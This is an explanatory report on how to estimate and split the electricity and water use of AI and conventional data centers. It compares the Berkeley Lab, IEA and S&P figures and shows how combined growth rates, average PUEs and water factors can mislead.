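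The evidence doesn't show that AI facilities use more water per kilowatt-hour than conventional ones. Newer AI sites are better able to avoid evaporation, but their operators don't always choose to. AI buildings can still use more water in total because they use much more electricity. The AI training building in the earlier electricity comparison had an average IT load of 30 MW, and the conventional one averaged 1.7 MW. If both had a WUE of 0.55, the AI building would consume about 145 million liters a year and the conventional building about 8 million. The AI building would need a WUE of about 0.03 to match the conventional one's total.

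### Water consumed at power plants

Most coal, gas and nuclear plants boil water to drive turbines and then have to cool the steam. Many do this with evaporative towers like those at data centers. To estimate a site's share, analysts multiply its total electricity by the water consumed per kilowatt-hour generated:

power-plant water = IT electricity × PUE × liters consumed per kWh generated

Berkeley Lab estimated that power plants consumed 4.52 liters of water per kWh supplied to US data centers in 2023, slightly above the national average of 4.35. It assigned each county to the organization that balances supply and demand on the local grid, then combined data on each plant's generation and water consumption with data on power flowing between regions. At that rate, it estimated that supplying data centers with electricity consumed nearly 800 billion liters for the year, about 12 times the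 on-site total.

Much of the 4.52 liters is water that evaporates from the reservoirs of hydroelectric dams. Analysts disagree about how much of this loss to assign to electricity. They can count all of a reservoir's evaporation, or subtract what the land and river would have lost without the dam. They can then assign the whole amount to electricity, or divide it between electricity and the reservoir's other uses, such as irrigation, flood control and recreation. Masanet gives an example in which these choices change the US figure for hydropower from 4.32 to 84 liters per kWh for the same reservoirs.

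The factor is much lower without hydropower. Gaster derives 0.47 gallons (about 1.8 liters) per kWh for plants that generate electricity from heat, using estimates from the US Geological Survey and a national laboratory. He attributes most of the gap between this figure and Berkeley Lab's to hydropower. His regional figures, which include hydropower, range from 0.13 gallons (0.5 liters) per kWh in California, which has many solar farms, to 2.1 gallons (7.9 liters) in the Pacific Northwest, which has many dams.

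A council also needs to know how much water a new data center would add, which an average for the existing grid doesn't measure. The average assigns the data center a share of the water that every plant in the region consumes, including evaporation from decades-old reservoirs that the data center doesn't enlarge. The water it adds depends on which plants run more, or get built, to supply it. New wind and solar farms would add very little. A new gas plant with evaporative towers would add much more, but Gaster reports that dry cooling can cut a plant's water consumption by over 90%. Fans for dry cooling use 1% to 1.5% of the plant's output, compared with 0.5% for a wet tower, and the plant performs worse on hot days.

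Berkeley Lab did not account for electricity that data centers generate on site or buy under direct contracts with power producers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all report that they match their electricity use with renewable power. Counting these contracts would sharply lower the companies' calculated water use at power plants. But a data center with a solar contract can still draw on gas or nuclear plants at night, so the contracts don't show where water was consumed.

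Using a local factor for the water consumed by power plants can change an estimate substantially. For the Olmo 3 project, Morrison and colleagues obtained a factor of 1.29 liters per kWh for their training site in Texas, which buys power from Austin Energy. The site's closed-loop cooling consumed no water, so they assigned all of the project's operating water, about 15.8 million liters, to power plants. With Berkeley Lab's factor of 4.52 liters per kWh, the total would have been about 56 million liters. Many published factors are also old. Masanet found that one projection to 2030 used a factor based on data from 1995 to 2000.

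### A 100 MW example

Suppose a site's IT equipment draws an average of 100 MW all year, which is 876 million kWh. At the lowest and highest hyperscale WUEs, 0.10 and 1.36, it consumes between 88 million and 1.19 billion liters on site. These are averages of about 0.06 and 0.86 MGD. At a PUE of 1.15, the whole site uses about 1,007 million kWh. The water consumed to generate this depends on the factor:

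| Factor for power-plant water | Liters per kWh | Billion liters a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest, with hydropower | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Berkeley Lab, US data centers in 2023 | 4.52 | 4.6 |
| Plants that generate from heat, US average | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Austin Energy | 1.29 | 1.3 |
| California | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On average, most of a data center's water use happens at power plants, but this can be wrong for a particular site. With Berkeley Lab's factor, power plants consume about four times as much water as even the most water-intensive site. With California's factor, a site that evaporates a lot of water consumes more than twice as much as its power plants.

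The extra electricity that dry cooling needs varies by site and season. In Nevada, one company's data center that relies mainly on non-evaporative cooling has an annual PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than another of its sites that relies heavily on evaporation. If the evaporative site had a PUE of 1.10, the difference would be 0.07 to 0.11. Technology companies say that evaporative cooling can cut electricity use by 25% to 35%. The two findings are compatible because the larger saving applies especially in summer, when dry sites may need chillers. If a dry site's PUE reached 1.5 on a hot afternoon and an evaporative site's stayed at 1.1, the evaporative site would use 27% less electricity for the same computing load.

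An increase of 0.1 in PUE adds 0.45 liters at power plants for each kilowatt-hour of IT electricity (0.1 × 4.52). The table applies this to two versions of the 100 MW site:

| | Cooling towers | Mostly dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| WUE | 1.36 | 0.10 |
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| On-site water, billion liters | 1.19 | 0.09 |
| Power-plant water, billion liters | 4.55 | 4.95 |
| Total, billion liters | 5.74 | 5.04 |

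The dry version saves 1.1 billion liters on site and adds about 0.4 billion at power plants. Dry cooling would instead increase total water use if the evaporative version had a WUE of 0.38, because it could then save at most 0.38 liters per kilowatt-hour on site while adding 0.45 at power plants. With Austin Energy's factor, the same rise in PUE adds only 0.13 liters, so dry cooling would lower the total in nearly every case. Das, of the University of Alaska Fairbanks, criticizes the usual argument for dry cooling because it leaves out the water used at power plants.

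Measurements from two data centers in Phoenix, Arizona, show the same trade-off. In 2019, one with 54 MW of IT capacity used dry coolers, and the other, with 34.5 MW, used cooling towers. The site with towers consumed more water but had lower monthly PUEs. Its WUE in the peak month was about 1.46 times its annual average, even though its IT load was nearly constant. The buildings may also differ in age or design, so cooling may not explain the whole gap in PUE. In *Energy and water dynamics in data center cooling*, Karimi, Shinh and colleagues modeled air-cooled and evaporatively cooled data centers in Phoenix for every hour of the year. The air-cooled sites had higher PUEs but consumed less water, even counting the water consumed at power plants.

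### Different places, different water

Adding on-site and power-plant water use is useful for comparing designs, but the total doesn't show the burden on any particular river or town. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026), a Harvard University study, estimates the two separately for 472 facilities with about 20,000 MW of capacity. It estimates that they account for roughly 300 billion liters of water consumption a year, with 74 billion on site and 226 billion, or three-quarters, at power plants. Its scenarios range from 205 to 451 billion liters.

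Estimates of on-site and power-plant water use both depend heavily on assumptions. Guidi and Dominici assigned hydropower 8.0 liters per kWh. If hydropower is counted as using no water, their total falls to 202 billion liters and the power-plant share to 63%. Their average for power plants is about 1.9 liters per kWh (226 billion liters ÷ 116 billion kWh), less than half of Berkeley Lab's 4.52. Using the lab's figure would raise the power-plant share to 88%.

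The study also uses the same WUE for every site, so its map of on-site water use shows where large data centers are, not which ones evaporate the most. Its on-site total is probably somewhat high, because it equals 0.64 liters per kilowatt-hour of total electricity, and more per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, whereas the hyperscale companies' reports average 0.55. The study covers hyperscale data centers in general and doesn't separate out AI.

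The geographical findings are more reliable because they held in all the scenarios. Sites that consume a lot of cooling water in water-stressed river basins are mostly in the western and south-central United States. Sites whose electricity requires the most water are often in the East, where coal and gas plants supply much of the power. Three of the 24 grid regions account for 59% of the water used at power plants, while 16 of the 85 river basins account for 51% of the water used on site. In Virginia, the largest US data center market, power plants consume much of the water, so a local permit for cooling water would not cover it.

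Data centers mostly buy treated drinking water from local suppliers, whereas power plants mostly use water that is not fit to drink. Water evaporated at a data center therefore takes up capacity in a town's treatment works and pipes, unlike water evaporated at a distant power plant.

The same volume of water use can matter far more in one river than in another. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which a standard 250 MW site would take almost none of the available river flow at The Dalles, Oregon, during drought, but about 43% in Phoenix. In Uruguay, Google switched a planned data center from evaporative to air cooling after the country's worst drought in seven decades and public opposition to a plan to use 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day. Air cooling protects the local drinking water supply, even if the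 extra electricity it uses requires more water elsewhere.

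## Estimating national and global totals for each category

Adding up the electricity use of every data center in a country requires figures for thousands of buildings, and operators publish none for most of them. Analysts instead use top-down estimates, extrapolation or bottom-up models. Only bottom-up models readily separate AI from conventional computing.

### Three kinds of estimate

A top-down estimate starts from measured or reported electricity use, such as utility sales or company accounts. Ireland, for example, compiles its national total from meter readings. The IEA uses company reports as a partial check on its model. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, while the model estimates 166 TWh for all hyperscale data centers worldwide. The 110 TWh is itself partly an estimate, because the IEA inferred Amazon's electricity use from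 its water figures. Neither meter readings nor company totals separate electricity use by type of server.

Analysts can extrapolate a total by multiplying the energy of one AI query by an expected number of queries, or by extending a past growth rate. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that per-query extrapolation was never a good way to estimate data center energy use. Simple text prompts account for only a few percent of the electricity that AI-focused data centers use, so a total based on them misses most of the load. Extending past growth is also risky, as Berkeley Lab found when it overestimated server power in 2016.

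A bottom-up model multiplies the number of installed machines by their average power and adds overhead. Market research firms record whether a server contains accelerators, so the modeler can calculate totals for AI and conventional servers separately. Most published estimates of AI's share of the total therefore come from bottom-up models that use commercial shipment data. These data are expensive and mostly confidential, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but rarely the inputs.

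Some analysts count buildings instead of servers. EPRI adds up existing and announced data center projects in the United States, then assumes what fraction developers will complete and how heavily they will use the finished sites. Its estimates show where demand may appear but provide little information about the servers inside the buildings.

Mytton's 2022 review of 258 estimates from 46 publications found only two reliable sources, Berkeley Lab and Borderstep, a German research institute. Both used bottom-up models.

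### Berkeley Lab's model, step by step

Smith and colleagues begin with server and chip shipment counts bought from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. IDC expects server shipments to rise from 5.9 million in 2024 to 9.1 million in 2028, and the lab extends that forecast to 10.6 million in 2030. Accelerator shipments rise from just over 7 million chips in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.

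Research firms estimate chip counts by forecasting revenue from accelerator sales and converting it to units with an assumed average price and product mix. They also consult server makers, memory suppliers and chip factories. Customers place orders only six months to two years ahead, so figures for later years are much less certain.

The lab then converts the number of chips into a number of servers. It assumes two, four or eight chips per server for GPUs, depending on the model, and five or six for custom chips. This gives about 1.5 million accelerated servers shipped in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030.

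Next, it calculates how many servers are in use:

servers in use = last year's servers in use + new shipments − retirements

The number of servers retired each year equals the number shipped one lifetime earlier. The lab assumes that accelerated servers last five years on average and other servers 5.7 years. Suppose companies install 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million accelerated servers in five successive years. With a five-year lifetime, all 15 million are still running at the end. With a four-year lifetime, the first million have been retired and 14 million remain, which is 7% fewer. If companies had installed 3 million every year, the same change in lifetime would cut the total by 20%. The assumed lifetime therefore matters less when installations are growing, because the oldest servers are a smaller share of the total.

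The lab multiplies the number of servers in use by their average power, using the formulas in the section on measuring a facility's electricity use. In the reference case, a server with eight GPUs averages more than 4 kW from 2026, and one with four GPUs just over 2 kW. The average for servers with custom chips rises from 0.95 kW in 2024 to over 2 kW in 2030. The lab then adds storage, networking and overhead, basing overhead on modeled PUEs for each type of data center.

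The total is 192 TWh for 2024 and 649 TWh for 2030. Applying the earlier percentages to the 2030 total gives 357 TWh for AI servers, 68 TWh for conventional servers, 52 TWh for storage and networking, and 172 TWh for cooling, power losses and other overhead.

Dividing 357 TWh a year by nearly 19 million AI servers gives an average of about 2.1 kW each, which agrees with the power figures above. The 29.6 million conventional servers average about 0.26 kW each.

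The 649 TWh would be 11.8% of US electricity use in 2030, up from 4.7% in 2024. The lab takes its forecast of total US electricity use from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Under that forecast, data centers would account for about a third of the growth in US electricity use from 2024 to 2030, assuming that both organizations count data center demand the same way.

### What drives the 2030 range

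Smith and colleagues ran four alternative cases, each changing one part of the AI inputs. They also combined the most extreme values to get a low and a high bound.

| Case | What changes | 2030 total, TWh | Difference from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | | 649 | |
| Consolidated deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 | −10.8% |
| High custom chips | 15% more custom chips | 664 | +2.4% |
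| Low accelerator lifetime | 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | −9.1% |
| High inference energy | Idle power and inference utilization both 30% instead of 20% | 782 | +20.6% |
| Low bound | Lowest values combined | 521 | −19.6% |
| High bound | Highest values combined | 843 | +29.9% |

The lab did not vary the PUEs or the energy use of conventional servers, storage or networking. The entire 322 TWh difference between the low and high bounds, which is more than all US data centers used in 2024, therefore comes from assumptions about AI servers and the overhead they cause.

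Not varying the estimate for conventional servers has little effect on the range. IDC's forecast of total server shipments for 2028 is now 20% higher than the one the lab used in its 2024 report, but 20% more electricity for conventional servers in 2030 would add only about 14 TWh, or 20 TWh with overhead at a PUE of 1.45. That is 3% of the reference total.

The largest single change comes from inference. In the high inference case, companies buy the same machines, but electricity use rises by 133 TWh. AI servers account for roughly 100 TWh of the increase, and overhead accounts for most of the rest. Data centers would still need the same grid capacity, which the lab estimates at 148 GW in 2030, assuming that average demand is half of connection capacity. Forecasts of capacity and electricity use can therefore be wrong independently of each other.

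The 30% idle assumption is plausible, since the measurements described earlier found that servers with loaded models idle at roughly 20% to 35% of rated power. There is much less evidence for 30% utilization. The lab also ran no case with inference servers less than 20% busy, although the university and low-traffic measurements suggest that some are. Its range therefore mainly covers the possibility that inference uses more energy than assumed.

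The result of the lifetime case depends on whether companies replace chips that fail early. Smith and colleagues cite reports of chips lasting only one to three years in some uses, and a statement by Google that eight-year-old TPUs remain fully used. They hold shipments constant, reasoning that companies already allow for expected lifetimes when they order. With shorter lifetimes, about 16 million AI servers are then in use instead of 19 million. If companies instead replaced chips that failed early, electricity use would fall by less than 9%, or not at all.

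The lab calls the combined bounds a stress test and considers it unlikely that every input would reach its extreme at once, but it does not assign the bounds a probability. The bounds also do not account for a technical breakthrough, a market crash or a shortage of grid power, any of which could push the total outside the range.

### What changed since the 2024 report

The lab compared successive IDC forecasts of AI chips and found that recent estimates of GPU and custom chip shipments in 2030 were as much as half the earlier ones. Yet IDC's revenue forecasts rose substantially between mid-2025 and December 2025. Smith and colleagues conclude that the market is shifting to fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips.

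Part of the fall comes from a change in what counts as one chip. A modern accelerator can contain several dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. IDC now forecasts high-end GPUs in units equivalent to Nvidia's B300, based on the number and size of dies. If a forecast of 10 million single-die chips were restated in two-die chips, it would fall to 5 million, but total power use would be similar because power rises with die area, which hasn't changed. An analyst who multiplied the new count by the old power per chip would wrongly halve the estimate of AI's electricity use.

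The lab also added custom chips, such as Google's TPUs and Meta's own accelerators, which its 2024 report left out. These chips made up 27% of accelerators shipped in 2024. The lab counts all of them as installed in the United States, which probably makes its figure somewhat high. The consolidated deployment case partly allows for this.

The 2026 update also lets a lower chip forecast reduce accelerated servers without adding conventional ones. The 2024 report fixed the total number of servers, so lowering the count of GPU servers automatically raised the count of conventional ones. At the lab's 2030 averages, removing 100,000 AI servers would save about 1.8 TWh a year, but the old method would add back 100,000 conventional servers using 0.2 TWh. This artifact has a small effect on estimated electricity use but a larger one on the estimated number of conventional servers.

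Together with the lower utilization for inference, these revisions changed the estimates for recent years only slightly. The update estimates 14% growth in 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023, compared with 176 TWh in the 2024 report. For 2028, its reference case is 464 TWh, near the middle of the earlier range of 325 to 580 TWh. The headline range rose from 6.7% to 12% of US electricity in the old report to 9.5% to 15.3% in the new one, mostly because the old range is for 2028 and the new one is for 2030.

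### The IEA's global split

The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025. In its April 2026 projection, the Base Case, the total reaches about 950 TWh in 2030 (945 TWh in the detailed tables). Our World in Data gives the agency's split between building types:

| Global data centers, TWh | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | 155 | 465 |
| Conventional | 330 | 480 |
| Total | 485 | 945 |

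AI-focused data centers rise from 32% of the total to 49%, slightly less than the rounded growth rates in the IEA's slides imply. For these figures, the IEA classifies whole buildings and counts those with large numbers of accelerated servers as AI-focused.

The agency adapted Berkeley Lab's method. It takes server shipment data mainly from IDC and compares them with data from Omdia and other sources. It also applies the lab's US-based estimates of how long servers last and how heavily they are used to the whole world. To divide the global stock among countries, it uses IDC's regional sales, data center revenues, project databases and a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption. The country figures are therefore less reliable than the global ones.

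The AI figure depends mainly on the number of accelerators shipped each year, which grows 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. By 2030, the industry adds about 20 GW of accelerated servers a year. Supply limits make a much faster rise unlikely in the near term. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. New memory plants take about two years to bring into operation.

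The IEA's three alternative cases give between 833 and 1,008 TWh in 2030:

| 2030 case, TWh | Hyperscale | Colocation and service providers | Companies' own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 378 | 355 | 213 | 945 |
| Lift-Off (faster AI adoption) | 404 | 380 | 225 | 1,008 |
| High Efficiency | 390 | 371 | 107 | 868 |
| Headwinds (slower adoption, delays) | 275 | 303 | 255 | 833 |

Unlike Berkeley Lab's range, this one comes partly from sources other than AI. In the High Efficiency case, electricity use at companies' own data centers halves, while hyperscale and colocation sites use slightly more than in the Base Case. The whole saving comes from companies' own sites, to which Berkeley Lab assigns no AI servers. The lower end of the range may therefore depend largely on how quickly companies move ordinary computing into larger, more efficient buildings.

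The IEA's cases, which it describes as exploratory, range from 942 to 1,637 TWh by 2035. The agency has since published *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), part of its new *World Energy Outlook*, so reports using the April figures should date them.

### Why two similar models disagree about the United States

For recent years, the IEA and Berkeley Lab nearly agree on US electricity use. For 2030 they are far apart:

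| US data centers, TWh | IEA | Berkeley Lab |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 183 | 192 |
| 2025 | 224 | about 234 |
| 2030 | 426 | 649 |

Overhead accounts for about 62 TWh of the 223 TWh gap, and the equipment for the other 161 TWh. The lab's average PUE for 2030 is 1.36, and the IEA's for the United States is 1.23. The lab's IT electricity is 477 TWh (649 ÷ 1.36). Multiplying that by the IEA's PUE gives 587 TWh, which is 62 TWh below the lab's total of 649 TWh.

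The same comparison shows that the agreement on 2024 is partly luck. The IEA estimates slightly more IT electricity for that year than the lab does (139 TWh against 132) but less overhead, and the two differences nearly cancel out.

Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between the lab's and the IEA's US figures for 2030 to assumptions about how many servers and accelerators companies will buy. They compared their result with the IEA's 2025 report, but the April 2026 update hardly changed the US figure. Replacing the IEA's US figure with the lab's would raise the world total for 2030 from 945 to 1,168 TWh, well above the Lift-Off case. In the lab's projection, US AI servers alone would use 357 TWh, excluding cooling, which is over three-quarters of what the IEA expects all AI-focused data centers in the world to use.

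The IEA gives more weight to obstacles. It reports waits of two to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines, along with local opposition and investors' growing doubts about AI spending. The lab did not model limits on grid power, so its figure is closer to what the forecast equipment would use if companies could power all of it. However, shipment forecasts already reflect some shortages, and the lab's chip data are recent and detailed.

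Mytton doubts the highest scenarios because companies have a strong incentive to improve efficiency, as they did in the 2010s. But he notes that one of the biggest savings of that decade came from moving work out of inefficient company server rooms. AI companies already use efficient hyperscale buildings, so they cannot repeat that saving. Neither argument shows which US figure is better, and planners can reasonably use either 426 or 649 TWh as a central estimate.

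### Why S&P's global total is 60% higher

The market information company S&P Global puts data centers' electricity use at 788 TWh for 2025, 303 TWh more than the IEA. The Energy Institute, a professional body, publishes S&P's figures in its annual *Statistical Review of World Energy*. The two estimates also differed for 2020, at 411 and 270 TWh, according to Our World in Data.

Cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes and the IEA does not, probably uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, or half to two-thirds of the difference between their estimates. Miners run specialized chips that belong in neither the AI nor the conventional category. Without mining, S&P's estimate is 588 to 638 TWh, still 21% to 32% above the IEA's.

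The rest of the difference probably comes from the methods. S&P starts with the installed capacity of data centers and assumes how heavily operators use it, whereas the IEA adds up the electricity used by servers, storage, networks and cooling. Capacity-based totals depend heavily on the assumed load. The IEA puts world capacity at 114 GW in 2025 and average load at 48% of that. At 60%, the same data centers would use 599 TWh, which is within S&P's adjusted range. Neither organization publishes enough detail to show whether load explains the difference.

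Mixing sources can give a badly wrong estimate for conventional data centers. Subtracting the IEA's 155 TWh for AI from S&P's total leaves 633 TWh, nearly twice the IEA's figure of 330 TWh. Most of the excess comes from cryptocurrency mining and differences in method.

### Other 2026 estimates

Few other organizations publish separate totals. Gartner forecasts that AI-optimized servers will use 47% of the world's server electricity in 2026. This is compatible with the IEA's 32% for 2025, because Gartner's figure is for a later year and covers only servers, leaving out storage, networking and cooling.

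The IEA's 2025 report, summarized in *Energy demand from AI*, also divides growth by type of server. Accelerated servers account for almost half of the global increase between 2024 and 2030, conventional servers for about 20%, and other equipment and overhead for the rest. The IEA's 2026 figures divide growth by building type and attribute about two-thirds of the increase from 2025 to 2030 (310 of 460 TWh) to AI-focused data centers. This larger share includes cooling and other equipment in those buildings.

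The Energy Information Administration (EIA) covers a longer period but combines all servers in one total. Its *Data center electricity use on the rise* projects that US servers will use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050, excluding cooling. The high case assumes AI servers make up a growing share of the stock. The low case assumes power draw falls by 10% every three years after 2040, beyond past trends, which would make it about 30% lower by 2050. The low figure is only 5% above the 425 TWh that Berkeley Lab expects US servers to use in 2030. An analyst should not join one organization's near-term forecast to the other's long-term one.

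EPRI estimates from construction projects that all US data centers will use 383 to 793 TWh of electricity in 2030. The IEA's figure and Berkeley Lab's both fall within this range, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### Checking a stated AI share

A claim such as "AI uses a third of data center electricity" is usable only if the reader can answer six questions about it:

- What year does it cover? Berkeley Lab's 55% for AI servers is a forecast for 2030. Applying it to the 2024 total would give 106 TWh, almost certainly too much, because AI servers were a much smaller part of the stock that year.
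- What region does it cover? Our World in Data estimates that AI-focused data centers use about 0.5% of the world's electricity and probably around 2% of US electricity.
- Is "AI" a type of building, server or workload? The IEA's 32% is for buildings and Gartner's 47% is for servers.
- Does the total include cryptocurrency mining? The IEA's 155 TWh is 32% of its own total but only 20% of S&P's.
- Does AI's part include cooling and power losses? As worked out earlier, including them raises Berkeley Lab's 55% to about 62%.
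- Who counted the chips, and when? A careful source names the research firm and the release date, and says whether the count includes custom chips and whether chips sold by US companies may be running abroad.

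## How combined figures mislead, and when combining is right

Even an accurate, recent and clearly defined total or share can mislead someone who applies it to the wrong kind of data center. Many combined figures mislead because the mix of AI and conventional data centers varies by place and from year to year. Other claims credit AI alone with changes that conventional computing helped to cause.

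### One growth rate for two groups

Data centers worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA. AI-focused data centers used 50% more, and the agency's figures imply that conventional ones used about 6% more. In 2025, all data centers used 485 TWh and AI-focused ones used 155 TWh, which leaves 330 TWh for conventional ones. Dividing the 2025 totals by their growth rates gives about 414 TWh for all data centers in 2024 (485 ÷ 1.17) and about 103 TWh for AI-focused ones (155 ÷ 1.5), which leaves about 311 TWh for conventional ones.

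| Global data centers, TWh | 2025 | Growth in 2025 | 2030 if that growth continued | 2030 in the IEA's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | 155 | 50% | 1,177 | 465 |
| Conventional | 330 | 6% | 442 | 480 |
| The two added together | 485 | | 1,619 | 945 |
| All data centers at one rate | 485 | 17% | 1,063 | 945 |

Extending the combined 17% rate for five years gives about 1,060 TWh, while extending the two groups' rates separately gives about 1,620 TWh. The second result is higher because the faster-growing group makes up more of the total each year. AI-focused sites used a quarter of the electricity in 2024, so growth of 50% there and 6% elsewhere averaged 17%. By 2025 they used nearly a third, so the same two rates would average 20% in 2026 and 35% by 2030. Anyone who holds the combined rate at 17% is therefore assuming, often without realizing it, that AI's growth will slow.

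AI's growth will probably slow, so the separate calculation is the worse forecast. In its final year, it has AI-focused data centers adding 392 TWh, an average of about 45 GW. The IEA expects the industry to install about 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, which could not draw that much even at full power. The IEA's projection of about 950 TWh takes such limits into account. It implies that growth slows to about 25% a year at AI-focused sites and rises to about 8% at conventional ones. Splitting the total shows where the growth is, but a forecast also needs evidence about how many chips companies can buy and power.

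A single year's growth rate is a poor guide to later growth, even within one model. In Berkeley Lab's reference case, by Smith and colleagues, US data center electricity use grows by 14% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, and then by about 21% a year. Extending the 14% rate from the 2024 level of 192 TWh would give 421 TWh in 2030, and extending the 29% rate would give 885 TWh. The model's own figure for 2030 is 649 TWh.

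A forecast that compounds a single growth rate for "data centers" over several years probably contains this error. The error can be large for a town whose mix of AI and conventional data centers differs from the world's. If a town's data centers are all conventional and grow at the worldwide conventional rate, a load of 100 MW reaches 134 MW in five years. A forecast of 17% growth a year would put it at 219 MW, and the utility might build for 85 MW of demand that never appears.

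### An average that improves while no building does

Smith and colleagues estimate that the average PUE of US data centers fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024. They attribute the drop primarily to servers' electricity use shifting to the types of data center with the lowest PUEs, those with liquid-cooled AI servers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the typical building became more efficient.

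A simple example reproduces the same fall without any change to a building. Suppose a country's conventional data centers have a PUE of 1.60 and its AI data centers 1.15, and only the amount of AI computing changes:

| | IT electricity, TWh | PUE | Total electricity, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, first year | 80 | 1.60 | 128 |
| AI, first year | 10 | 1.15 | 11.5 |
| All, first year | 90 | 1.55 | 139.5 |
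| Conventional, later year | 80 | 1.60 | 128 |
| AI, later year | 40 | 1.15 | 46 |
| All, later year | 120 | 1.45 | 174 |

The average falls from 1.55 to 1.45 because AI's share of the IT electricity triples, from 11% to 33%. Meanwhile, the electricity lost or used for cooling rises from 49.5 to 54 TWh. Even if the conventional sites had worsened to a PUE of 1.65 in the later year, the average would still have fallen to 1.48.

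In the US, too, the ratio improved while overhead grew. Overhead's share of data center electricity fell from 36% in 2018 to 31% in 2024, but total use rose from about 76 to 192 TWh, so overhead rose from roughly 27 to 60 TWh.

Changes in the estimated mix can also make efficiency appear to worsen. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* gave an average PUE of 1.4 for 2023, while the later estimate for 2024 was 1.45. Smith and colleagues kept the earlier report's method for PUE but estimated less AI electricity for recent years. Less efficient buildings therefore count for more in the average, which probably explains most of the difference.

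The error is likely when an author presents a falling average as progress and gives neither the PUE of each group nor its share of the load. With those figures, an analyst can recalculate the later average using the first year's shares. In the example, that gives 1.55 in both years and shows that no building improved.

### The flat 2010s and the forecast that missed AI

*Two Machines, One Name*, an essay by Mellars that argues for keeping the two types of data center apart, cites a 2020 paper in *Science* by Masanet, Shehabi and three others. They found that the world's data centers used only about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although the number of compute instances (units of computing that run jobs) had grown by about 550%. Energy per instance therefore fell to about a sixth of its 2010 level (1.06 ÷ 6.5 = 0.16), or by roughly 20% a year. Electricity use by US data centers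 was also nearly flat, at about 60 TWh a year from 2010 to 2016.

This record does not establish that efficiency will absorb AI's growth too, though people sometimes use it to argue that. As Mytton notes, operators cannot repeat the move out of companies' own server rooms, whose share of US server electricity fell from over 60% in 2014 to about 10% in 2023. The record also ends just as AI hardware became noticeable in the totals.

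Berkeley Lab's own forecasters missed that change. In the main scenario of the lab's 2016 report, US data center electricity use stayed constant through 2020. It could fall in the alternative scenarios, which assumed more efficient practices. The lab now estimates that actual use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of those scenarios, which it says did not capture the rise of AI. The forecast for 2020 was too low even though it started from a 2014 total that was slightly too high.

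The combined total gave forecasters little warning of the growth in AI servers' electricity use. The 2024 report estimates that AI servers used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023, which implies growth of about 65% a year. At that rate, AI servers would have added little more than 1 TWh in 2017 to a national total of over 60 TWh, or about 2%. Separate figures for AI servers would have shown the growth years before the total did.

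A claim deserves suspicion if its evidence of stable electricity use ends before about 2018, or if it combines many years of conventional computing with a few years of AI. The flat decade shows that computing can grow fast without electricity use doing the same. Similarly, Omaar and Pasricha (2026) point out in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* that a report that data centers used twice as much electricity as last year does not show whether they became less efficient or did far more work. They want US agencies to develop measures of energy per unit of work. Those measures would have to treat AI and conventional work separately, because the two have no common unit of output.

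### Average water use applied to AI

Google's study of Gemini prompts put water consumption at 0.26 milliliters for the median text prompt. Google multiplied the prompt's IT electricity, 0.22 Wh, by an average WUE for its data centers, which also run search, video and cloud services. That average must have been about 1.2 liters per kWh (0.26 ÷ 0.22).

The water a prompt consumes depends on which data center answers it. At the lowest and highest WUEs that large US operators report, 0.10 and 1.36 liters per kWh, the same prompt would consume 0.02 or 0.30 milliliters. Google's figure also leaves out the water that power plants consume. With Berkeley Lab's factor of 4.52 liters per kWh, generating the prompt's 0.24 Wh would consume another 1.1 milliliters, about four times the published amount. Google's number is a reasonable average for the company, but a town that hosts one of its data centers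 cannot use it to estimate local demand.

Estimates of AI's total water use have the same weakness. Alex de Vries-Gao estimated that AI's water footprint in 2025 was between 312.5 and 764.6 billion liters. Operators do not report separate figures for AI, so he applied company-wide averages to his estimate of AI's power demand. Such averages cannot show whether AI sites use more or less water per kilowatt-hour than a company's other buildings.

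For forecasts, the choice of an average can matter more than the amount of electricity. Masanet combined the lowest and highest values from published US studies to see how far apart two estimates for 2030 could be:

| US data centers in 2030 | Lowest values | Highest values |
|---|---|---|
| IT electricity, TWh | 295 | 612 |
| On-site water (WUE), liters per kWh | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| PUE × power-plant factor, liters per kWh | 1.04 × 1.11 = 1.15 | 1.75 × 7.6 = 13.3 |
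| Total water, liters per kWh of IT electricity | 1.37 | 15.8 |
| Total water, trillion liters | 0.4 | 9.7 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 24. Electricity accounts for a factor of 2.1, and water per kilowatt-hour for a factor of 11.5. The power-plant figures differ mostly because the studies treat hydropower differently, but the two WUEs reflect different assumptions about how far operators will shift to liquid cooling. A single national WUE for 2030 therefore depends on a guess about how much of the load will be AI and how operators will cool it.

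Most studies do not justify that guess. In 80% of the studies Masanet reviewed that used a WUE, the values did not match the technology, place or period being studied, or there was too little information to tell. Some used the same WUE for every year of a long forecast. The usual sign of this error is a WUE given without a date, location or type of data center.

### "No more water than an office building"

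The claim that most data centers use no more water than a large office building comes from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission. The audit's summary says "most" and adds that a few use substantially more. *Data Centers and Water Use*, a fact sheet from the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, attributes a more precise figure of 83% to the audit.

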